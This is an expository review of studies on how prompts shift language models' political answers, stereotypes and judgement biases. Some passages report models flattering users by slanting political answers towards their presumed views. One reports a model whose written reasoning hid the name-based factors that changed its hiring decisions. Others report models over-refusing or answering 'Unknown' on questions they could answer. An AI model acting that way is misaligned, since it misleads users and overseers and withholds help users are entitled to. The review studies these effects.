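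Prompting also works less well for unusual combinations of views. In a follow-up, Bućan and colleagues wrote four personas that each combined an economic position with a position on government, such as left-wing and authoritarian. They plotted each model's average result for each persona on a square, with one axis per topic, and measured the area the four points enclosed. Qwen, Grok, GPT-5 and Kimi covered 31% to 39% of the square, while Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini covered 13% to 15% and stayed near the middle. Six of the seven models came closer to the familiar pairings, left with libertarian and right with authoritarian, than to the other two.

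The personas also changed the models' views on topics that the persona descriptions didn't cover. The authoritarian right-wing persona moved every model to the traditional side of the society axis, although its description covered only economics and government. Bućan and colleagues point out that the questionnaire may partly explain this, because its items can link the axes.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, found a similar gap with a different questionnaire, the Political Compass Test. They ran eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models through 300 variations of the prompt, in 14 languages. The smallest model answered as if at random. Given an authoritarian left-wing persona, the other seven chose left-wing answers to 74% of the economic questions on average. They chose authoritarian answers to only 48% of the social questions, close to the 50% expected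 if they had ignored the content.

On the Bayesian account of prompting, we would expect this result for a rare combination of views. If most left-wing writing in the training data is also socially liberal, the word "left" makes authoritarian answers less likely, even though the rest of the persona calls for them. Debevc and colleagues don't establish the cause, and safety training could have the same effect. A sensible next step would be to try worked examples of the missing combination.

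Outright refusals were rare in these political tests. When Bućan and colleagues explicitly allowed DeepSeek to refuse, it did so in 5 of 420 cases under extreme personas, though they didn't repeat this check on the other six models. Some recent closed models refuse more when the prompt describes the user instead of the model. In *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 initially refused 17.9% of survey questions that came with a description of the user. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of these questions even after retries, and it failed to answer more often when the user was conservative. Averaging only the usable answers could misstate how far the prompt moves the model.

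### Slant that nobody asked for

A user can shift a model's stance without trying to. A model's tendency to agree with its user is usually called *sycophancy*, and Fu and colleagues tested two ways it might arise. In one condition, the prompt described the user, for example as a "Faith and Flag Conservative", but gave no opinion. In the other, the prompt contained a first-person opinion but no description of the person who held it.

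All 13 models leaned towards the views they associated with the description. The gap between the furthest right and furthest left shifts ranged from 4.0 points for Mistral-Small-3.2 to 15.8 for Kimi K2.5. Most models also leaned towards a stated opinion, but those that moved more for a description tended to lean less towards stated opinions (the two rankings had a correlation of −0.76). Llama-3.3-70B moved little for a description (4.6) and a lot for an opinion (10.3), while Kimi K2.5 moved away from stated opinions. A test that uses only stated opinions would therefore have missed Kimi's strong response to descriptions.

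Giving the model a persona of its own changed its baseline answers but didn't stop it from tailoring them to the user. The persona explained at most 1.3% of the variance in how far the user's details moved the answers. The prompt may have encouraged tailoring by asking for an opinion for "a user whose background is provided below". A company that adds customer profiles to its system prompt may be creating much the same situation.

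The wording of a question can change a model's answer even when the user gives no personal details. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked seven open-weight and three closed models pairs of questions about politics in the United States, Britain and Australia. The questions in each pair differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". They use the term *ideological mimicry* for a shift towards the side that a user's words suggest. Changing the terms reversed the side the model favoured in 16.9% of pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones.

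| | Multiple choice | Written answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

The closed models varied widely around their average. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of pairs, close to the open-weight average, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in at most 0.9%. Whether a model is closed is therefore a poor predictor of how it will respond to loaded terms.

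Some of the reversals will have happened by chance, since models sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same prompt. The figure for open-weight models' written answers also ranges from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which of three models judges them. The direction of the effect is more certain, because random variation would not consistently favour one side. All ten models shifted towards the side that the terms suggested in both formats, by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale.

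Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the paired terms don't mean exactly the same thing. "Illegal", for example, makes a claim about the people concerned, and a reader who takes that claim into account isn't just reacting to style. This difference in meaning distinguishes the test from one that swaps a comma for a hash sign, but it also makes the test realistic, because people on opposite sides of an issue use different words for it.

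Stronger cues had larger effects. When a question contained a one-sided assumption, such as that immigrants put pressure on public services, answers differed by an average of 1.14 points between the two sides. When the prompt stated the user's ideology, answers to liberals and conservatives differed by between 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 1.48 points (Qwen 3.6 27B). The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

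These experiments put the political signal directly into the prompt, but real conversations may contain only hints. The best evidence on the effect of such hints comes from *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project. The project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races during the last days before the 2026 midterms. A browser extension sent questions about candidates, the administration, voting and local election news through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two judge models rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), with the memory setting hidden from them.

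Memory changed the slant by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, beyond the variation between repeated answers in the same setting. On average, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would move an answer from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

Most users wouldn't notice such a small change in a single answer, and the judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, both with memory on. In one, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer without memory and a recommendation of the Democratic candidate with it. The results are preliminary, and they probably understate the effect on people who often discuss politics with ChatGPT, because the average includes users whose memories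 contain nothing political. Users can avoid this influence by turning memory off, though the model may still see their name and approximate location.

### Whether a model has opinions of its own

A paragraph of text can make the same model answer like a socialist or an authoritarian, so it may seem odd to say that the model itself believes anything. One view is that a model has no opinions, only a range of characters, and that its answers without a persona deserve no special status because they come from one more character, the helpful assistant that post-training produced. Bućan and colleagues come close to this view when they argue that a model must have some default position, and that this position matters much less than how far instructions can move it.

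A model's "default" position is also hard to measure. Debevc and colleagues found that a model's measured position changed with the language and with how the instructions were worded. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues cite work by Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel (2026) in which audit scores changed with the stated identity of the person asking, although the survey questions stayed the same. A survey that gives the model no persona may therefore partly measure how the model responds to someone who seems to be a researcher.

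The opposing view starts from the fact that playing a role doesn't erase a person's opinions. An actor who plays a tyrant every evening can still vote for a liberal party. A persona prompt is an explicit request for a performance, so a convincing performance shows that the model can represent an opinion but doesn't show whether it has a different one. On this view, the relevant evidence is a lean that persists across many questions and wordings when nobody has asked for a role.

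Debevc and colleagues found a left-wing and libertarian lean in the larger models. Without a persona, Gemma 3 27B chose the left-wing side of 71% of the economic questions and the libertarian side of 70% of the social ones, averaged over all the variations of the prompt. The 1-billion-parameter version scored 50% on both, so its position near the centre reflected random answers, not moderate views. Telling the 27-billion-parameter model to be a centrist made its answers milder but did little to change which side it chose. On economic questions, its use of "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" fell from 61% of answers to 21%, but it still chose the left-wing side 64% of the time.

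The two views partly disagree about what an opinion is. If an opinion is just a stable tendency to favour one side, the larger models have opinions on some subjects. The evidence is weaker if an opinion must also rest on reasons that the holder would defend under pressure, because changing the vocabulary can reverse the answer. That standard may be too strict, since people's survey answers also depend on how a question describes the issue. A more direct test would ask a model to argue a position in character, then to drop the role and give its own view, and would check whether that view changes with the character it played.

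A model's default tendency matters to its users whether or not it counts as an opinion. Most people never write a political persona, and memory moved the average answer in the Princeton study by only about a tenth of a point. Those users therefore get something close to the default, even from a model that a determined prompt-writer could steer to almost any position.

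## Telling a model not to stereotype

A political persona gives a model a position to take. A model told not to stereotype must instead disregard something it has learned, such as the association between nurses and women, while still using everything else it has learned about nurses. Studies of such instructions conflict, partly because some score guesses about pronouns and others score decisions about job applicants.

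### A test with pronouns

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. One of the paper's examples is "The doctor asked the nurse how her day was." The model has to choose whom the pronoun refers to from the two occupations and "Unknown". Half the sentences are ambiguous like this one, where "her" could grammatically be either person. In the other half the grammar settles it, as it would in "The mechanic called the nurse and thanked him", where "him" can only be the nurse.

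The Apple team scored each occupation by its *selection bias*:

selection bias = how often the model picks the occupation when the pronoun is male − how often it picks it when the pronoun is female.

If a model picks the nurse in 20% of the relevant sentences with a male pronoun and 80% of those with a female one, the selection bias for nurses is −60 points. The overall score is the average absolute value of this bias across 40 occupations, so leanings towards men and women don't cancel out. The ideal score is zero.

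The researchers tested each model in two ways. In one, the model only continued a text, and they checked which occupation it gave a higher probability. In the other, it answered an explicit multiple-choice question. The paper calls the first result the bias before prompting, though a text to continue is also a prompt in the broad sense. Across occupations, the correlation between the two sets of results was at least 0.94 for all four models (Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B).

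### The size of a bias and its pattern

The bias can change in size even when the correlation is high. The invented figures below show one set of biases and two ways a prompt might change them.

| Occupation | Before | A tenth as strong | Reversed, half as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | +60 | +6 | −30 |
| Cook | +10 | +1 | −5 |
| Nurse | −70 | −7 | +35 |
| Average size | 46.7 | 4.7 | 23.3 |
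| Correlation with "before" | | 1 | −1 |

In the third column, the prompt has removed 90% of the bias, yet the correlation is perfect. Llama 3 70B showed a similar pattern. Its average selection bias was 22.0% when it continued a text and 9.9% when it answered the multiple-choice question, while the correlation was 0.94. Asking the question more than halved the bias without any instruction about stereotypes, but the model still stereotyped largely the same occupations in the same directions.

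A strong correlation is also easier to get than it may seem. WinoBias has 20 occupations in which most American workers are women and 20 in which most are men. A model that follows the expected stereotypes for both groups will usually show a strong correlation, even if the order within each group changes. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.98 for age stereotypes on another benchmark, but that figure comes from only two groups, old and not old, with five random seeds each. Sivakumar and colleagues say their correlations don't establish that the earlier bias causes the later one.

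### Remedies tried on Llama 3 8B

The same team tested several prompts meant to reduce the bias. In the table, accuracy refers to the sentences where grammar settles the answer.

| Prompt | Selection bias | Correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 27.8% | 0.98 | 94.9% |
| Plain instruction | 25.8% | 0.96 | 94.2% |
| Self-correction, explaining first | 29.0% | 0.97 | 94.0% |
| Self-correction, answering twice | 29.6% | 0.97 | 93.6% |
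| Neutral placeholders | 5.7% | 0.69 | 90.3% |
| Opposite stereotype, "all" | 18.1% | −0.62 | 87.9% |
| Opposite stereotype, "most" | 9.3% | −0.47 | 96.0% |
| 100 counter-stereotypical examples | 20.6% | 0.92 | 90.5% |

The plain instruction was the most effective of the eleven tested, which included a request for "a completion that promotes gender equality" and an order to consider only the grammar. The plain instruction lowered bias on ambiguous sentences from 48.7% to 42.2% but raised it on clear ones from 7.3% to 9.5%.

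Self-correction seems to have increased bias slightly, but the comparison may be unfair. For the other models, the paper gives these methods a separate baseline, presumably because they put the question differently. On Llama 3 70B, bias was 12.7% at that baseline, compared with 9.9% for the ordinary question, and explaining first reduced it to 9.0%. Explaining first also reduced bias by 1.4 points from the separate baseline on both Falcon and Mistral. The paper's text describes reasoning step by step as an improvement for Llama 3 8B, but its table shows no improvement, with a bias of 34.4%.

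The placeholder method asks the question in neutral terms first, then repeats it with the original ones. For the sentence about the doctor and the nurse, the neutral version might mention only "person A" and "person B". This method produced by far the lowest bias, but it also reduced accuracy on clear sentences, from 98.4% to 91.4% on those that fit the stereotype and from 91.5% to 89.3% on those that went against it. The gap between the two narrowed because accuracy fell more on the sentences that fit the stereotype, which the model had found easier.

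A prompt can counter a stereotype by stating its opposite, a false claim such as "all flutists are men, and all drummers are women". With "all", the model did better on counter-stereotypical sentences than on stereotypical ones (95.4% against 80.5%), so its bias had reversed. With "most", both figures were above 95%. Irrelevant claims such as "all people are alive" left the bias at about 29%, so the content of the claim mattered. The method is practical only for someone who already knows which stereotype to expect and doesn't mind false statements in the prompt.

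The result with 100 examples is weaker evidence than it seems that prompting can't overcome a stereotype, because the examples gave the model less evidence than their number suggests. Each was a clear sentence with a pronoun that went against the stereotype, and Llama 3 8B already got over 91% of such sentences right. Tong and colleagues' argument implies that such examples add little evidence, and they add even less about ambiguous sentences, where most of the bias was. Choosing more examples from the occupations with the worst bias lowered the score further, to 15.1%. This often reversed the bias on clear sentences, but the usual stereotypes remained in a weaker form on ambiguous ones.

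A balanced mixture of 100 examples reduced selection bias to 18.3%, but accuracy on clear sentences fell to 83.1%. About a third of the examples were ambiguous sentences with "Unknown" as the answer, so the model may have learned to answer "Unknown" more often. This lowers selection bias because the model then picks neither occupation.

### The same prompts on other models

The remedies that worked best for Llama 3 8B had different effects on other models. The table omits Mistral because its figures without a remedy are identical to Llama 3 8B's in every column, which is probably a copying error.

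| Selection bias with | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 27.8% | 9.9% | 28.2% |
| Plain instruction | 25.8% | 11.8% | 29.7% |
| Neutral placeholders | 5.7% | 6.0% | 18.0% |
| Opposite stereotype, "all" | 18.1% | 29.0% | 15.5% |
| Opposite stereotype, "most" | 9.3% | 18.1% | 12.3% |

Stating the opposite stereotype with the word "all" reversed the direction of Llama 3 70B's bias and nearly tripled its size. We would expect this on the log-odds account if the false claim shifts both Llama models by a similar amount, since the larger one had much less bias to overcome. In Falcon, the same claim reduced the bias without reversing it. A prompt like this therefore has to match the strength of a particular model's stereotype, and a good correction could become excessive after the model is updated.

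Placeholders lowered the bias of all three models in the table. Sivakumar and colleagues still count them as a failure on Llama 3 70B and Falcon, because the correlations stayed high (0.88 and 0.93). Someone who cares about the number of stereotyped answers might see the fall from 9.9% to 6.0% as a success. The result for Falcon is harder to call a success, since its accuracy on clear sentences dropped from 92.8% to 77.1%.

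The paper suggests that stronger reasoning makes a model more responsive to such remedies. Four models are too few to show this, and placeholders weakened the correlation more in the 8-billion-parameter Llama than in the 70-billion-parameter one.

### Benchmarks on which instructions work

Other researchers have found much larger benefits. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) helped start this line of work. It asked models questions about social groups and added a request for an unbiased answer. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) tested similar additions on decisions about people. Telling the model to ignore demographics, or telling it that discrimination is illegal, reduced its discrimination score to about 0.15, where 0 means no discrimination. The decisions still correlated about 92% with the original ones,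 so the instructions hadn't simply made them random.

In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) tested how instructions affect a model's use of stereotypes that the prompt only hints at. Their questions build on BBQ, a benchmark of short stories about two people. In one story, person A has wrinkles, person B has smooth skin, and one of them is trying to help the other remember a party. The question is who has trouble remembering things. The ambiguous version doesn't contain enough information to tell, so the right answer is "Unknown".

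Without any anti-bias instruction, eight open-weight models had an average bias of 0.31 on these ambiguous questions, where 0 means no lean and 1 means every answer follows the stereotype. When the story named the groups directly, as in "an old man", the average was only 0.05. The table shows how prompting affected bias on the hinted version.

| Prompt | Average bias | Correct ("Unknown") |
|---|---|---|
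| No instruction | 0.31 | 27% |
| Instruction to be fair | 0.13 | |
| Instruction and five examples | 0.06 | 89% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.13 | 56% |

The same instruction reduced bias by 90% in Qwen3-32B and by 38% in Llama-3.1-8B. The examples nearly eliminated most kinds of stereotype, but caste bias remained at 0.23 on average and at 0.56 in Llama-3.3-70B.

These results seem far better than those from WinoBias, but the two tests reward different behaviour. In an ambiguous BBQ question, a model can remove its bias completely by answering "Unknown", and five examples can easily teach it to do that. It may then also say "Unknown" when the story does contain the answer. Vedula and colleagues' accuracy figures for clear stories couldn't have shown this, because they exclude "Unknown" answers.

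Yang, Zhan and colleagues did count those answers in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025). They used a prompt from *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that tells the model to think first about how to avoid stereotypes.

| Model and prompt | Ambiguous stories, correct | Clear stories, correct | Clear stories, "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
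| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 35.9% | 77.3% | 13.4% |
| Mistral-7B, avoid stereotypes | 85.3% | 37.1% | 54.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, ordinary | 78.6% | 89.1% | 7.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, avoid stereotypes | 98.0% | 71.5% | 26.8% |

The prompt worked very well on the ambiguous stories, but it cut Mistral's correct answers to clear questions by more than half. Both models are old, and newer ones may be better at recognising when a story contains the answer. Anyone who adds an anti-bias instruction should still test it on both kinds of question, because the usual bias score doesn't penalise a model for refusing to draw a justified conclusion.

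More detailed procedures may do better than a general request to reconsider. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapted five methods that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. It compared guided revision, in which the model uses such a method to revise its answer, against worked examples, further training and eleven existing techniques. Across three models and five bias benchmarks, guided revision with training and guided revision alone had the two best average ranks. Self-correction therefore probably does not fail in general, although the poor results on Llama 3 8B show that it can fail.

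### Hiring decisions with realistic detail

An instruction that works on a short test question may not work in the long prompts that companies use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whether to interview job applicants. They gave each model the same résumés with different names, so any difference in interview rates between groups had to come from the names. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

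In a simple version of the task, the gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real recruiter's prompt might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap between Black and White applicants rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no.

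Having those commercial models write out their reasoning first removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never revealed the problem. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

All the gaps favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that an old stereotype persisted despite the instruction. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description was responsible, but the gaps stayed about the same size after they removed it. Their main results don't include the realistic prompts without an anti-bias instruction, so they show that such instructions didn't guarantee equal treatment, but not whether the instructions reduced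 the gaps, had no effect or helped cause them.

Some newer models treat applicants almost equally without being told to. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, each on 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in name. The prompt required a yes or no answer and included nothing about bias.

| Model | Released | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
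|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 for Black names | |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 0.14 for Black names | 0.11 for men |

The gaps for GPT-5.4-mini are small enough to be due to chance. None of the models released since 2024 significantly favoured White applicants or men, and most slightly favoured Black applicants and women. Gao and colleagues think that changes in post-training explain the reversal, but they compared finished models and didn't test the training itself. Their prompt gave the employer's name and location but didn't describe its culture, so these results don't show how GPT-5.4-mini would respond to the details that affected earlier models.

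An equal chance of an interview also doesn't guarantee an equal salary. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Each résumé had a male and a female version with the same work history, education and skills, but with different names and pronouns. Some descriptions also differed, so a man might be a "technical lead" and a woman a "people manager". One prompt cast the model as a hurried recruiter with no training in avoiding bias, and another as a senior expert with formal fairness training. In both roles, every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

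The fairness-trained expert role may have reduced part of the gap. Keita and colleagues kept the descriptions the same and changed only the name, title and pronouns. Three of four models gave the male version a higher estimate in the recruiter role, but only one did in the expert role. The two roles also differed in experience and working methods, so the mention of fairness training may not explain the difference.

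Assigning a model a role can also increase its bias. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), Llama 3.2 judged people by short texts in two dialects, one of them African American English. Giving the model the role of "an unbiased linguistic analyst" widened the gap in bias scores between the dialects from 1.19 to 1.47 on a 10-point scale. The model still listed "lazy" and "stupid" among its top descriptions of the African American English speakers.

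None of these studies tests an anti-bias instruction on a leading model from late 2026. The closest evidence comes from the smaller commercial models in *ImplicitBBQ*. Without any instruction, Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had bias scores of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.03 on the hinted questions, well below the open-weight average of 0.31. GPT-5-mini correctly answered "Unknown" only 42% of the time, but its guesses rarely favoured the stereotype.

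### Possible reasons why stereotypes persist

One possible explanation is how often each occupation appears with each pronoun in the pretraining text. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest this only as a possibility, but some of their results fit it. The base versions of Mistral and Falcon already had almost the same pattern of occupational bias as the instruction-tuned versions, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. The pattern in the tuned models also matched the make-up of the American workforce, which the training text probably reflects to some degree.

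This is compatible with Gadhia and colleagues' finding that post-training made female characters much more common in OLMo 3's stories. If post-training raises the share of women in every occupation by a similar amount, mechanics are still male more often than nurses, and the correlation hardly changes. However, frequency alone doesn't explain the hiring results well, because newer models often favour the groups that older ones disadvantaged.

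Stable attention patterns are another possible explanation for the bias. Mistral 7B has 1,024 *attention heads*, the small components that carry out attention. Sivakumar and colleagues compared how these heads linked occupations to pronouns with and without the multiple-choice instruction, and found noticeable differences in only three. But both prompts contained the same sentence, so similar attention to it is unsurprising and doesn't show that these heads cause the bias.

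A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers replaced the output of the ten most biased heads with its average value, so they no longer responded to the particular sentence. Selection bias fell from 34% to 27%, and accuracy rose. Those heads therefore contribute to the bias, but most of it remained, and changing the top twenty heads worked less well than changing ten.

A model might also fail to follow the instruction because it can't recognise a stereotype. Yang and colleagues showed models a story, a question and an answer, and asked whether the answer was biased. Llama2-7B-Chat usually identified the biased answers, but it also labelled more than 90% of the unbiased ones as biased. A model that labels any mention of a social group as biased can't reliably tell a stereotype from a justified conclusion. This could explain why anti-bias prompts led to so many answers of "Unknown".

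*Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (2025), however, found that small models could correct stereotyped answers without being able to identify accurately which group the stereotype concerned. They may have learned to give a certain kind of answer when asked to be fair. That would be enough for a test where "Unknown" is usually right, but not for a decision that requires weighing evidence about a person.

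In *ImplicitBBQ*, Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer a question about a person described as Muslim, or named Mohammed, but gave a stereotyped answer when the only hint of religion was that the person prays five times a day. Post-training may have taught the model to avoid stereotyped answers when certain words appear, while leaving the association itself in place. If so, a general instruction to be fair would help only if it led the model to detect the hint. Vedula and colleagues found that such an instruction often does help, so prompts may be able to influence the underlying association.

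### Hiding the cue

If a model can't reliably ignore a piece of information, the prompt can leave it out. The neutral placeholders partly do this, although that method restores the original words in its second step. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation* (2026) describes a version in which the model removes the information itself. A Qwen model and a GPT model could each send a question to a fresh copy of itself. When told to disregard race and gender, they mostly removed those details before asking the copy, and then mostly adopted its decision.

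Removing names and pronouns doesn't always remove the cue. When Karvonen and Marks added a college affiliation to résumés without names, the models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. In the salary study, the "technical lead" style of description raised estimates in all eight combinations of model and role tested, even when the name and pronouns stayed the same. Removing every possible hint would also remove much of the information an employer needs.

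People with access to a model's weights can try to remove the cue inside the model instead. Karvonen and Marks averaged the model's internal activity for Black and White applicants, and for men and women, and used the differences to find directions associated with race and gender. While the model ran, they moved its activity to the midpoint along each direction. This usually reduced the hiring gaps to under 1 point and always to below 2.5. It also removed most of the gap caused by college affiliations. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by between 0.1 points (Mistral Small) and 3.7 points (Gemma-3 12B).

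Some requests, such as one for a story about a nurse, have to include the occupation that cues the stereotype. The simplest remedy is to specify the nurse's gender in each request, much as the words "his partner" did in Rios-Sialer's experiment. The user can choose the gender by tossing a coin, so the model doesn't have to produce an even split itself.

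## Warning a model about errors of judgement

A recruiter can delete a name from a résumé, but someone asking for a cost estimate or advice on a plan often has to mention a number, describe the options and say which one is already in use. Any of these details can sway the answer when it shouldn't. In *anchoring*, an earlier number pulls a later estimate towards it. In the *framing effect*, the answer changes when the same facts are presented as a gain instead of a loss. *Status quo bias* is a preference for an option because it is the current one. The invented pairs below would test for each.

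| Bias | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | "A random-number generator gave 4,275. Is the Danube longer or shorter than that in kilometres? How long is it?" | The same question with 1,900 |
| Framing | "The plan keeps 160 of the plant's 200 jobs. Should we adopt it?" | "The plan cuts 40 of the plant's 200 jobs. Should we adopt it?" |
| Status quo | "We use supplier A. Should we stay or switch to B?" | "We use supplier B. Should we stay or switch to A?" |

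The Danube is about 2,850 kilometres long, so the anchors are its length multiplied and divided by 1.5. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, spaced anchors this way and scored the result as

index = ln(estimate after high anchor / estimate after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor).

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. Estimates of 3,200 and 2,600 kilometres would give an index of 0.21 / 0.81, or about 0.26.

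A question can also frame a case by naming a possible answer. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, asked nine open models whether a legal problem was "a courts question" or "a consumer question", in plain and negated forms. Their strictest score counts a case only if the model gets all of its yes-or-no versions right, and there are at least 54 per case. This score could be near zero even when average accuracy was high. A model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 54 right in only 6% of cases. So the average shift between versions is a better guide to whether a remedy works.

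### Naming the bias

The simplest remedy is a warning. Zaynab Shahid tested one in *Cognitive Mirrors*, an October 2026 paper whose main results appear in a trade-press summary, Everything-PR's *AI Bias Warnings* (2026). Shahid asked each question twice, once on its own and once after a warning that named the bias, explained it and urged the model to avoid it. The analysis covers three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 20B), with only ten scenarios for each bias.

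The warning had no measurable effect on framing. Describing a choice as a gain raised the share of "yes" answers by 53 points without the warning and by 54 points with it. High anchors produced estimates 1.9 times as large as low anchors did. With the warning, the ratio was 1.6, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .15).

The anchoring result is less discouraging than the framing result. Going from 1.9 to 1.6 removes about a quarter of the anchoring on a logarithmic scale, which would be useful if it were real, but ten scenarios are too few to tell. Framing shows no sign of improvement, although a sample this small might not reveal an improvement of a few points.

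Other prompts meant to reduce anchoring have also worked poorly. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B on anchoring questions, naming the effect in some prompts but not in others. On invented quantities, the model's median anchoring index was at least 0.90 either way, and slightly higher when the prompt named the effect. Jhang cites work by Jiaxu Lou and Yifan Sun (2026) in which stronger GPT models kept anchoring despite instructions to ignore the anchor.

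An instruction to ignore something can also shift a model's answer in the intended direction and still make it worse. Jhang told models how a situation had turned out, then asked how likely that outcome had seemed beforehand. People tend to answer too high, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Gemini 3.8 Flash, on its high reasoning setting, answered about 3 points lower than when it didn't know the outcome. Telling it to set the outcome aside lowered its answers by almost another point. The instruction corrected for a human error that the model wasn't making, at least on this measure, though noise in the original estimates may account for some of the 3-point difference.

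### Changing how the model works out its answer

A set procedure might tell the model what to do differently when a warning doesn't. The obvious one to try is letting the model think for longer, since psychologists often blame these biases on fast, intuitive judgement. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this on seven models from four families, using 30 management scenarios, five for each of six biases. The models chose from numbered options, and the score was the shift in their choices between the neutral and biased versions, as a share of the scale. The average shift for anchoring was 0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-option scale.

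More reasoning didn't reliably reduce anchoring or any other bias, but the amount of reasoning varied less than the limits did. Kraishan set limits of up to 8,192 tokens, but GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting above zero, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 at the highest. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about the effect of several thousand extra tokens of reasoning. Jhang also cites two 2025 studies in which reasoning models anchored less than other models, though the models differ in more than how long they reason.

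One easily added line seemed to help a little. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell on all five items that tested it. The average fall was 0.015, less than a tenth of the effect, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057). Five items are hardly enough to settle whether the line works. Even when all five move the same way, a test that counts only the direction of each change can't give a p-value below .0625.

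On the framing items, all seven models shifted in the opposite direction to people, by about a third of the scale on average. A warning written for human readers, such as "don't be tempted by the gain", could make such a model's error larger. Telling the model that both descriptions refer to the same facts seems safer because it doesn't assume which way the model errs, but Kraishan tested neither wording.

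Asking for several estimates is another way to change the procedure. Averaging a person's repeated guesses can improve accuracy. Jhang tried something similar in November 2026, asking for five estimates with weights in one reply and taking the weighted average. The table gives the average anchoring index on factual questions with an irrelevant anchor, and what that index means for anchors spaced like those in the Danube example.

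| Model | Index, one estimate | Index, five estimates | High-anchor answer ÷ low-anchor answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | 0.34 | from 2.15 to 1.32 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | 0.20 | from 1.03 to 1.17 |

The method removed most of the anchoring from a small, strongly anchored model, but introduced some into a larger model that had almost none. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed little anchoring when they gave a single estimate, so there was little to correct. These results are descriptive averages, and Jhang's planned statistical tests didn't confirm that the method reduced anchoring in any model.

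### When arithmetic removes the framing effect

A procedure works much better when the question has an answer that the model can calculate. In another of Jhang's experiments, a population was 60% group A and 40% group B, and the prompt gave either the success rate or the failure rate of each group. Both versions asked for the overall chance of success. With invented success rates of 70% and 10%, the answer is

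0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 10 = 46%.

The other version would give failure rates of 30% and 90%, which combine to 54%. The model then has to subtract that from 100%. If it doesn't, its two answers will differ by 8 percentage points.

| What the prompt requested | Average gap between the two versions (points) |
|---|---|
| One estimate | 9.2 |
| Arithmetic, then an estimate | 0.0 |
| Five estimates | 0.2 |
| Five estimates with weights | 4.0 |

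Asking for the arithmetic removed the gap completely when results were averaged over four models. This framing effect differs from the one in Shahid's study, where the model had to say yes or no to a choice. Showing the working fixes a missed subtraction, but a manager can't calculate whether keeping 160 jobs is good enough.

Averages can mislead here as well. Using five weighted estimates instead of one cut the error on these questions by an average of 5.8 points across four models, but only because Gemma 4 26B's error fell by 31.5 points. For the other three, the error rose by 2.8 points on average.

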